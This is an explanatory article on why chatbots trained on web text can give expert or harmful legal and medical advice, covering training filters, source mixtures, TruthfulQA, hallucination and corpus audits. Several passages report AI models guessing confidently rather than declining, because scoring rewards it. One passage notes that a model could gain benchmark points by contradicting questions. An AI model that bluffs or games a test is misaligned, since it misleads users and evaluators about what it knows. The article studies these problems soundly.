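# Expert and harmful advice from chatbots trained on web text, and how users can tell them apart

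## How web text becomes advice, and what the averaging claim says

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a statistical model that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers fit these models to enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web. People now ask chatbots questions they used to take to a doctor, a lawyer or a search engine.

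Web text on those questions comes from very different sources. A page about back pain may be a clinical guideline, a thread where patients share their experiences, or marketing content, meaning text that a clinic, law firm or other seller of professional services publishes mainly to win clients. A chatbot can reproduce any of them in the same confident tone. People often explain chatbot advice by saying that it is the average of the internet, and that on law and medicine this average is mostly advertising. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how chatbots turn web text into answers.

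### From web page to answer

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of text, called a corpus. The standard objective is to minimise cross-entropy (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). At each position in the corpus, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average penalty. The formula doesn't account for whether a statement is true or who wrote it. Each token from a guideline counts the same as one from a clinic's sales page, and a statement that appears on a thousand pages is counted a thousand times.

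Developers, though, filter web pages for quality before training on them, using rules or classifiers to decide which pages enter the corpus. Commercial labs publish little about their filters, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, released its whole pipeline, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules (a blocklist of spam and adult sites, limits on length and symbols, a list of stock spam phrases, and an English-only requirement) removed 84.6% of them. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. In the final training mix, web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia together with Wikibooks 0.04%.

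Removing copies does not necessarily remove repeated advice. If two hundred clinics paste the same article onto their sites, the copies collapse into one or a few, but if two hundred copywriters each put the same dubious advice into their own words, all two hundred versions can survive. For the PDFs, the team also discarded any document in which spam and search engine optimisation (SEO) keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words. SEO is the practice of writing and arranging pages so that they rank high in search results. Such a rule, or a list of spam phrases, is unlikely to catch a competently written article on a law firm's site.

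Finer filters score pages for quality, and marketing content has a fair chance of doing well. The usual method is to have a large language model grade a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to imitate those grades across the whole corpus. The grading instructions in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a widely used corpus, award up to five points for educational value. A page can earn the first point even if it contains "advertisements and promotional material"; later points reward coherence, focus and fit with school teaching. The customary threshold for inclusion is three points. But the scores also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, keeping the information unchanged, and ran both versions through three such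 classifiers. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Between 5% and a little over 7% of the rewritten pages cleared the threshold although their originals had scored two or less. Most rejected pages stayed rejected, and the automatic rewriting may have altered some content along with the style. Still, marketing departments can produce text in an encyclopedic style too, so these filters may not reliably pick out expertise.

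The Olmo 3 classifier works differently but has a similar weakness. Its positive examples came from collections of chat exchanges and plain-language explanations, and its negative examples came from ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, and a personal injury firm's "frequently asked questions" page also resembles one.

Pretraining produces a text predictor, and post-training turns it into an assistant using chosen examples, ratings and rewards. Developers first give the model example answers to imitate, then train it on people's preferences. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) describes two common ways to do the preference training. Developers either fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and optimise the chatbot against it, or train the chatbot on those choices directly. Lin stresses that post-training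 changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining, rather than adding a removable filter over a neutral core.

Post-training adds little marketing text directly, so the risk at this stage is indirect. A rater without medical training who compares two answers about a thyroid result is in much the same position as the patient, and may reward the one that sounds better. Post-training also helps produce the uniform assistant voice, which removes signs of where the advice came from. A chatbot's answer can closely follow a clinic's page without showing the logo and booking button that a reader of the page would see.

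The last stage is retrieval, in which the system searches for pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model as material for its answer. Lin cites a test of factual questions on which retrieval improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6 to 49.0%. The benefit depends heavily on what the system searches. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, describes a version that searches a trusted body of content, such as verified material from a legal publisher. A general chatbot that searches the open web has no such collection. Marketing content can enter most directly through these searches, because its writers are paid to make it rank highly, and it can enter within days of publication. Olmo 3's web corpus, by comparison, stops at the end of 2024.

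### The averaging claim

The averaging claim is that a model trained on web text returns the popularity-weighted average of that text, and so favours common marketing content over rarer expert content. "Average" is best read as the answer that most pages give. A literal average makes little sense, because a model trained on both "you have two years to sue" and "you have three years to sue" does not answer "two and a half".

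There is a serious argument for the claim on that reading. Pretraining trains a model to match the frequencies in its corpus, so whatever many pages repeat becomes probable. On laypeople's questions about law and medicine, those who sell the service have the strongest reason to publish. A law firm, unlike a judge, can gain from writing an article on what to do after a car accident, because it may win a client. Much of what specialists write for each other is behind paywalls, which the crawler that gathered Olmo 3's academic papers did not bypass. Filters remove crude spam but keep fluent, well-organised explanations, including those written by good copywriters. Retrieval then searches a web where the same sellers compete for rank. So a chatbot typically gives the answer that sellers give, and a user needs expertise to notice.

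Plenty of anecdotes support the premise about who writes the text. A decade before chatbots became common, Above the Law (2013), a news site for lawyers, carried complaints about marketers who wrote "dreck" for law-firm websites. Xira's *A lot of legal content is now AI garbage* (2025) says that anyone with a ChatGPT account can now offer to write legal content at scale, often without the knowledge to get it right. Xira is a vendor with a commercial interest in that claim. Measurement is needed to establish how much of a training corpus such text makes up, and neither source counted anything.

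Two other steps in the argument are weaker than they look. First, "popular" has to mean frequent in the corpus, not widely read. A national health service's page with ten million visitors is still one document, and developers also alter the frequencies. Ettinger and colleagues gave extra weight to science and technology pages because smaller test models did better when trained that way. Second, marketing content isn't always bad. LexBlog's *LLM Trained On Credible Legal Blogs Published by Credible Legal Publishers* argues that blogs by lawyers whose reputations are at risk make better training data than noisy web text. LexBlog hosts lawyers' blogs, so it has a stake too, but the point about reputation is fair. Search ranking may also encourage accuracy, since Attorney at Law Magazine's *Can ChatGPT Write Law Firm Content?* warns firms that a page with factual errors could lose its place in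 Google's results.

Lin goes further and lists "the average of the internet" as one of six misconceptions. A model learns a distribution of continuations, including rare ones. What a user sees depends on the prompt, the post-training and the settings for choosing among probable tokens. Lin attributes bland consensus answers to product choices rather than mathematical necessity. He is right, but this helps laypeople less than engineers, because most people use the product with its default settings.

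Some practitioners' complaints resemble the averaging claim but concern a different problem, such as the detail lost when a chatbot summarizes expert advice. In *LLMs Make Legal Advice Lossy* (December 2025), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell describes clients who paste his written advice into a chatbot and read the summary instead. He compares the summary to an over-compressed photograph, which keeps the general impression but loses the detail. He says that choosing how much detail a client needs is one of the most important things he does for them, and that the summary overrides his choice without his knowledge. He also suspects, less confidently, that it replaces terms of art he wanted the client to learn, so the client misreads his next message.

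In Mitchell's cases, the expert text is in the prompt, and the client still ends up with less than they paid for. He makes no argument about marketing or training data. His evidence comes from his own practice, and he gives no counts. He accepts part of the blame and thinks he should write shorter.

### Why law and medicine are hard cases

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can judge it by cooking it, but often never learns whether legal or medical advice was good. Economists call such a service a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The idea goes back to *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). The standard survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), observes that even after a repair is done and billed, customers worry about whether all the work was necessary.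 IPKat's *Credence goods* (2016) applies the idea to litigation, where a client who has lost cannot tell whether the case was hopeless or the lawyer was poor. *Unregulated legal services*, guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on services such as will writing, notes that problems may not appear until many years after the purchase.

That literature is mostly about sellers who exploit what the buyer cannot see. A chatbot does not bill for the operation it recommends, but its answer can repeat a seller's bias if it follows text written by someone who does. Bad products ordinarily improve because customers notice the faults and complain, and this works poorly when customers cannot notice them.

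The right answer also depends on the facts of the case. A painkiller that is safe for one adult is dangerous for another with failing kidneys. In law, the answer also depends on place and date. Mitchell's own example, that authors own the copyright in their works, is true but dangerous to tell a client in business, where the rights usually end up with the employer or the customer. This can depend on whether the job fits the statutory definition of "work made for hire". Some creators can cancel deals after 35 years, and older works may fall under older rules. A general page, even one written by an expert, has to leave most of this out.

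### Harm, and four causes of a bad answer

Harmful advice here means advice that leaves a person worse off than competent advice would have, including through what it omits. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) asked four chatbots a question that had preceded a real poisoning, along with five common health questions. None repeated the original mistake, and he judged that the remaining problem was what the answers left out. This was one person's informal test, but it points to omissions, the kind of error a layperson is least equipped to notice.

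This definition of harmful advice sets a demanding standard. The Open University reports a survey in which only 52% of people with a legal problem got professional help, 11% got help from others such as family and friends, and the rest got none. For people with no help, a mediocre answer might be better than nothing and still count as harmful.

Bad answers have at least four different causes. Take someone who asks how long they have to sue after a car accident.

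The model may imitate bad text. If thousands of pages give a time limit as two years, the model may say "two years" to someone who lives where the limit is different. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. *TruthfulQA* acknowledges that a model may also fail a question for an unrelated reason, such as odd syntax, so a common wrong answer does not prove imitation.

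A model may also cite a statute or court case that no source contains, as in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, which exposed invented citations in a court filing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that pretraining would produce such errors even from a corpus with no errors in it. To generate valid statements, a model must be able to separate them from invalid ones, so any generator can also serve as a classifier. The paper proves that the generator's error rate is at least roughly twice that of the classifier. The classifier has little basis for judging facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and case citations seem similar. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, one would expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

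Third, retrieval may find a poor source, such as a firm's page that nobody has updated since the law changed, and the model may summarise it accurately.

Finally, the user may have left out the deciding fact. Perhaps the other vehicle belonged to the city, and claims against the city have a much shorter deadline. Lawyers in the ABA Journal's *Are more clients turning to artificial intelligence for legal advice?* complain that chatbots often lack the full history of a case. In medicine, Flashman's *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026) identifies the exchange between patient and model as the main weakness.

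The averaging claim is mainly about imitation. It also explains some of the problems with retrieval, because search rankings partly reflect popularity and sellers write pages to rank well. It does not explain invented court cases, which are not popular anywhere. Training a model only on specialists' writing would also not supply missing facts, such as who owned the other car.

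## Why a model trained on mixed text can give either answer

Next-token training teaches a model a conditional distribution, which is a set of probabilities for what comes next given the text so far, including the user's question. Two people can therefore describe the same car crash in different words and get opposite advice from the same model. The averaging claim is wrong that a corpus yields one answer to each question.

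### The source mixture

The average training penalty, −log p, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose a question appears many times, and 33.5% of the replies are "handle the claim yourself" while the rest are "hire a lawyer". A model that gives the two replies those same probabilities incurs an average penalty of 0.638. The penalty rises to 0.693 if the model gives each reply 50%, and becomes infinite if it gives either reply zero probability. Training therefore leads the model to keep both replies, each at roughly its frequency in the corpus.

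Different kinds of author produce those replies. Call each kind a source. The chance that a reply comes from a given source and contains a given answer is the chance of that source multiplied by the chance that its authors give that answer. Every reply has exactly one source, so adding up the products gives the total:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(source | question) · p(answer | question, source)

The bar means "given", and Σ means a sum over all the sources. The last term is how often authors of one kind give the answer when they deal with that question. It changes with the facts, since a lawyer who tells people to settle a scratched bumper themselves may answer differently once the question mentions neck pain. The term p(source | question) is the source's weight, the share of replies to this question, in these words, that such authors wrote. Bayes' rule breaks the weight down further:

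p(source | question) = p(source) · p(question | source) / p(question)

Here p(source) is the source's share of the corpus, and p(question | source) is how likely that source's writers are to use the question's wording. Dividing by p(question) makes the weights add up to one.

A model trained on mixed text can be described as a mixture of its sources, with each source weighted by its share of the text and by how likely it is to produce the question's wording. The claim that the model averages its training text describes the special case in which every source is equally likely to produce that wording, so the weights equal the shares. Real questions are usually worded in a way that is more typical of some sources than others.

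The formula describes the text exactly, but a trained model only approximates it, and post-training then shifts the probabilities. The model also gets no label for the source, so it has to infer the source from clues such as vocabulary. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models can group authors who share features and use those groups to distinguish true statements from false ones. Training experiments can test whether models separate sources this way.

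### A crash claim, with invented numbers

In this example, someone who has had a minor crash asks whether to handle the insurance claim without a lawyer, and the right answer for this claim is yes. The figures below are made up.

| Source | Share of text | Authors who recommend handling it oneself | Weight when the question uses expert wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing pages | 70% | 20% | 33% |
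| Forums | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Experts | 10% | 95% | 57% |

Weighting the probabilities by the shares of text gives 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.335. The model gives "handle it yourself" a probability of 33.5%, so "hire a lawyer" is the more likely answer. The averaging claim is right for these numbers.

Now suppose the user writes "property damage only, no injury, liability admitted", and that 60% of expert texts on minor crashes use wording like this, against 5% of marketing and forum texts. Multiplying each source's share of the corpus by the likelihood of this wording gives 0.035 for marketing, 0.010 for forums and 0.060 for experts. Dividing each by their total, 0.105, gives the weights in the last column. The blend is now about 66%, so the most likely answer has changed even though experts wrote only a tenth of the corpus.

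The two answers become equally likely when the wording is about 4.7 times likelier in expert text than in marketing text. Wording that is 12 times likelier in marketing text has a smaller effect, lowering the blend from 33.5% to about 22%, because marketing already had most of the weight. A user who doesn't know the experts' vocabulary may never get the model to switch to the expert answer.

Users see only one answer from the blend, and how the system picks it depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the system draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. For other values, the usual method is to raise each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescale. At 0.5, the 33.5% becomes 20% and the 66% becomes 79%. Near zero, the system always picks the most likely answer, so a user gets "hire a lawyer" every time with the plain wording and "handle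 it yourself" every time with the expert wording. Real systems choose token by token, which is more complicated, but lower temperatures generally favour whatever was already more likely.

### When many authors beat one

Picking the most likely answer works like taking a vote among the authors, and the majority can be right more often than any single author. Suppose 25 authors answer a question that has two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 85% of the time.

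If all 25 authors pasted the same template, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. Even if only 13 use it, the other 12 can't outvote them. If all 25 make mistakes independently but are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform everyone it imitates. They use "expert" for anyone who produced training data, however unskilled. In their setting, one expert picked at random answers each question, and all are equally likely to be picked, whatever the topic. A model with unlimited data then learns the average of the experts' probabilities. Sampling from that average at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best expert, because the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

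A low temperature changes this only if the most likely answer under the mixture scores better across the test questions than the best single expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition holds for one expert who is correct apart from random errors. It also holds for a group of specialists who are each right within a field and guess at random outside it, provided the test covers at least two of the fields.

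Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained each model only on written records of games from the site Lichess, using games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect a lack of diversity, because the stronger group's moves varied less in common positions, which left a vote with fewer individual errors to cancel. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning for the model trained on players up to 1000 by 2.15 percentage points on average, but most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, with gains of more than 5 points in some.

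Chess players have no reason to favour one particular blunder. Law firms do have a reason to favour one particular answer about hiring lawyers.

### Whether marketing text meets the conditions

When the question is whether to buy a service, the sellers' errors probably lean the same way, even if none of them copied another. Every law firm that writes about minor crashes, for example, gains if the reader hires a lawyer. In the invented example with plain wording, a model at a temperature near zero picks the most common answer, so it never gives the right one. Even the marketing authors, the least accurate source, gave the right answer 20% of the time.

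Combining the same pages may give good answers to other questions. A firm gains nothing by being wrong about which photographs to take at the scene, and its mistakes about that will probably differ from the next firm's. So a chatbot could give good advice on the mechanics of a claim and poor advice on whether the reader needs help with it. A user who checks the mechanics, finds them correct and then trusts the rest would be misled.

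Errors that follow no pattern do surprisingly little harm. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web text in which half of the tokens it had to predict were random replacements, while keeping the amount of correct text the same. Its average penalty for poor predictions on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

They describe that rise as modest, but it means the typical probability of the correct token fell by half, from about 5.7% to 2.8%. The source mixture predicts almost exactly this drop, because if half the continuations are noise, the correct token keeps half its former probability and the penalty rises by log 2, or about 0.69. The noise is spread over tens of thousands of possible tokens, however, so the correct token can easily remain more probable than any other. Errors in marketing text are concentrated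 on one answer, which can therefore become more probable than the correct one.

Peng and Jin also tested less random errors, using text from a partly trained model as the flawed half. The penalty rose by 31.5% in a translation task, where the model was given a short passage, and by 17.9% in a summarisation task, where it was given a whole news article. They conclude that rich context protects a model from bad training text. Translation and summarisation differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that the training corpus has less influence on the answer when the question is detailed.

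Voting is also not the only way to beat one's sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. They therefore drop the assumption that every author is equally likely to address every question. Their mixture has the same form as the one above, with weights that depend on the question, and a model can do well by following whoever tends to write about the topic at hand. For two authors, a and b, they prove that the model can beat both only if

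E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an author's score on a question, g is the author's weight on that question, and E is the average over the test questions. In plain terms, authors have to write more about the things they get right.

To test the idea, Abreu and colleagues created simulated authors who each knew a little about a fictional world, and trained GPT-2 on what those authors wrote. Each author was right about only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough authors and they wrote mainly about what they knew, the model was almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy fell when authors wrote outside their own subjects. However, the false facts were random swaps of one name for a similar one, so none of the simulated authors wrote falsehoods in order to sell something.

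Abreu and colleagues give the example of a lawyer, who is more likely than other people to comment on questions of law. That is reassuring for most legal questions, but less so for whether to hire a lawyer for a small claim. Lawyers know the most about that subject, but they also have the strongest financial reason to publish one answer. The amount written in favor of an answer may therefore depend more on who profits from it than on whether it is true, and a model that follows the most prolific source will repeat that source's errors.

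### Popular errors in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA*, the 2021 test that introduced the term "imitative falsehoods", provided the best-known early evidence that models repeat popular errors. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, falsely answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that first cousins cannot legally marry in California. Given an instruction that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The test counts "no comment" as truthful. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which GPT-3 gave to 21% of the questions and the person gave to 87%.

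Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 made a remark about mirrors being glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This would be expected if larger models match their training text more closely, including its superstitions. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions, so odd phrasing alone doesn't explain the result. But the researchers had built the test to be hard. Over half its questions came from a set from which they had removed any that GPT-3 consistently got right. The 58% therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary users met such errors, even in 2021.

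Later models do much better. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the test's creators in January 2025, offers one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. It reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was probably close to human level. Scores now seemed to rise with size even in base models, which have had only pretraining. Chat models still scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement came from post-training. A chatbot can therefore avoid repeating a misconception that is common in its training text.

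These scores need to be interpreted with care. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden, which prompted the new version. The new version has a milder form of the same fault. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier that uses only surface features of an answer, such as its length and its use of words like "not". It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing any question. Some of this was hard to avoid, because correct answers to questions about myths often begin by denying the myth. A model could therefore gain points on this test just by habitually contradicting the question, though the result doesn't show that chatbots cheat.

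Developers can look up well-known misconceptions and train a model against them. Marketing claims such as "You should always have a lawyer review this" are harder to put on a list of misconceptions because they are sometimes true.

### Why invented details are a different problem

*Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework that separates fabrications from popular falsehoods. In this framework, a model hallucinates only if it can produce statements that are absent from the kind of documents it learned from. Inventing a court case counts as hallucination, but repeating a popular falsehood does not, because the falsehood appears in those documents.

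*Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise treats copied errors, which it files under "garbage in, garbage out", separately from errors about arbitrary facts. The full form of its bound on a model's error rate, where "sorting" means telling valid statements from invalid ones, is

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, so the fraction is tiny for a question such as someone's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, so the bound limits how low the model's error rate can go. A model that declines to answer whenever it lacks the fact can have a large δ and avoid this limit, so *Why Language Models Hallucinate* holds that fabrication is not inevitable.

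The link between one-off facts and errors rests on a statistical result from Alan Turing. The share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in a corpus, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model that answers a question about one of those has to guess. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because every capital appears many times.

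A model therefore becomes more likely to give a piece of bad advice as more pages repeat it, but less likely to invent a case citation as more pages repeat the real one. Adding expert text to the corpus could change how likely a model is to repeat the crash claim, yet thousands of obscure court decisions would still appear once or never. The model could still produce a convincing fake citation because it would have seen many real ones.

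Post-training reduces common misconceptions, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way developers score models encourages them to keep guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a filing deadline. A guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing always gives the better average score. The team's earlier paper found that nine of the ten widely used tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

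The effect appears in scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question include the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The 30% guess about the deadline would then have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

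Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model generates two answers to a question and declines to respond if they disagree. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. They did not show that any developer had done so. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but it is hard to tell how much of today's fabrication comes from scoring and how much from the difficulty of training a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

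Asking twice and comparing the answers works because guesses vary. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Shared marketing bias doesn't vary like that. In the crash example, with plain wording and a temperature near zero, the model would answer "hire a lawyer" both times, and the comparison would miss the bad advice.

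## What audits of training data show

The crash example assumed that marketing pages supply 70% of the text and experts 10%. The main audits of open corpora did not measure that split for law or medicine, but they narrow the possibilities. Web corpora contain far more text from organisations and shops than academic text. Quality filters remove much of the obvious advertising, but pages from law and health sites are unusually likely to pass the simplest filters.

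Whether marketing is "over-represented" in a corpus depends on the comparison. Comparing its share of the corpus with its share of the pages the crawler collected shows what the filters did. For judging the mix of sources, it matters more how much marketing there is relative to expert text on the same subject, because a developer could halve marketing's share and still have ten pages by law firms for every page by an independent expert.

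### How popularity enters a corpus

Most open web corpora start from Common Crawl, the archive that also supplied Olmo 3. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) interviewed its staff about how they choose pages. Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach a site by following links from other sites:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the fewest links needed to get from site y to site x, and the sum runs over all the other sites. If three sites link to x directly and ten more can reach it in two steps, x scores 3 + 10/2 = 8.

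The score affects whether Common Crawl visits a site and how many of its pages it collects. Each monthly crawl collects three to five billion pages, chosen from a database that held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. Common Crawl also adds points for pages it has not fetched recently, which gives obscure pages a chance of being included.

A national health service probably has many more inbound links than a local clinic, so this step should favour the health service, although links don't measure readership or accuracy. Sellers can also work on their links. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Burns (2026) describes search marketers who now track their sites' harmonic centrality in the hope of reaching AI models. Burns, who works for Common Crawl and in search marketing, notes that one link from a well-connected site can raise this score more than dozens from isolated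 sites. If 10,000 sites link to a hub, one link from the hub puts all of them within two steps and can add up to 5,001 to the score, compared with 24 for two dozen links from sites that have no inbound links.

Burns also suggests that well-linked sites appear in more of the monthly archives and so gain weight in training. Whether they gain weight depends on whether the developer removes duplicates. About half the pages in each crawl are ones Common Crawl has fetched before, and developers usually combine several crawls. Unless the developer removes the copies, a page that appears unchanged in twenty crawls counts twenty times instead of once.

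Link ranking probably matters less than the filtering that follows the crawl. *Craw4LLM* (2025), which proposes a more selective crawler, notes that developers often discard over 90% of the raw crawl.

OpenAI used a more direct measure of popularity for GPT-2 in 2019. It built a collection called WebText from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, later reused this idea. It made a newer collection of Reddit links and trained a classifier to keep the Common Crawl pages that resembled it. The Mozilla Foundation objects that Reddit's users, who are mostly white and male, do not represent any population. Upvotes also don't show that legal or medical advice is correct, since three people can upvote a page about tenants' deposits without any of them knowing the law.

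### Which sites survive the filters

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose pages filters remove, using the "about us" and "about me" pages on which site owners describe themselves. It covers 10.3 million websites with such pages, taken from Common Crawl data from 2020 to 2023. A classifier labelled 7.7 million of the sites as run by organisations and 2.6 million as run by individuals. The team sorted the sites into 50 topics by the words on their "about" pages, then ran ten common filters on one other page chosen at random from each site.

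One filter was a set of rules written for Gopher, an early language model, and later reused for several others. The rules remove pages shorter than 50 words or longer than 100,000, pages with too much repetition, and pages that contain fewer than two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". Lucy and colleagues named each topic after its most typical words.

| Topic | Pages the rules removed |
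|---|---|
| law, legal, firm | 19% |
| blog, like, love | 19% |
| insurance, care, dental | 20% |
| dr, medical, patients | 21% |
| health, care, mental | 21% |
| online, store, shopping | 40% |
| fashion, women, brand | 47% |

The results by occupation are similar. Of 780 self-described roles, counsellors and hypnotherapists were among the least affected, with 16% of their pages removed. Psychotherapists lost 17% of their pages and jewelry designers lost 42%.

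These differences had a modest effect on the corpus. The rules removed about 28% of all pages, so law pages' share of the remaining pages rose by only about 12%. If law pages had made up 2.0% of the sample before filtering, their share afterwards would have been about 2.2%. These rules alone could not have made marketing content dominate legal text.

Fashion pages were removed more often than law pages because they tended to be shorter and more repetitive. A third broke the length rule, compared with 13% of the law pages. Shops publish short product descriptions alongside pictures, while law firms and therapists write paragraphs. A page that passes the rules contains ordinary prose of reasonable length, but it may or may not be accurate. Hypnotherapists' and psychotherapists' pages passed at similar rates because the rules do not check claims about treatment.

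Other filters score a page by its resemblance to reference text such as Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues tested five of these, first keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages and then removing only the bottom 10%. Law pages scored well on the two filters based only on Wikipedia. A classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia articles put 18% of law pages in the top 10%. The other filter, which measures how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page, put 24% of them there, along with 16% of pages from the "dr, medical" group. Keeping only the top 10% under that filter raised law's share of the sample from 1.4% to 3.5%, a much bigger change than the simple rules caused.

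Research and university sites also scored well, with 26% of their pages in the top tenth under the classifier and 20% under the prediction-based filter. Strict filtering of this kind therefore raises the share of some expert text as well as text from law firms. Results for medicine were mixed. When the Wikipedia classifier removed only the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, the "insurance, care, dental" group lost 16%. None of the five filters placed the "health, care" group among its ten most or ten least favoured topics. The filter trained on pages linked from Reddit scored news sites highest and estate agents lowest, and did not affect law or medicine as strongly.

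Nearly all the filters also favoured individuals over organisations, even within the same topic. A reproduction of the filter used for GPT-3 placed 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations' pages. This preference may reduce the amount of corporate marketing in the training data, but some individuals, such as lawyers and therapists who work alone, also have services to sell.

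The study's clustering method pushes the 50 topics towards equal size, so the 1.4% is not an estimate of how much of the web is about law. Each site contributed one page, whatever its size. The "law, legal, firm" group could also include a legal aid charity, and the study did not rate any page for accuracy. It tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in sequence.

### How much of the text is commercial

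Another audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), estimated how much text each kind of site supplies to the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Annotators classified the largest sites in each corpus and a random sample of 2,000 others by purpose. Sites run by organisations or individuals supplied an estimated 46% to 57% of the tokens, depending on the corpus. Academic sites supplied about 3% and government sites under 1%. The estimates for online shops range from 18% to 33% but are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for C4 of about 2% to 38%.

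These figures are the audits' best support for the averaging claim, because they suggest that self-published text outweighs academic text by more than fifteen to one. However, the largest category combines law firms and clinics with charities, clubs and personal home pages. An academic medical centre could also count as an organisation. The figures also describe whole sites, and a single clinic's site may hold a price list, staff biographies and a good explanation of sciatica.

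Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, classified individual pages instead. They started with 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, already filtered by simple rules and stripped of duplicates. As with the educational-value filters, they trained small classifiers to reproduce a large language model's labels, here one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats for each page. On pages the large model labeled with high confidence, the classifiers matched its topic 93.5% of the time and its format 91.8% of the time.

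The team then applied two quality filters, each set to keep roughly the top-scoring 15% of the text. FineWeb-Edu scores educational value. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. Olmo 3 uses a similar approach. The table shows each category's share of the tokens.

| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
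| Health (topic) | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Crime and law (topic) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' own news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
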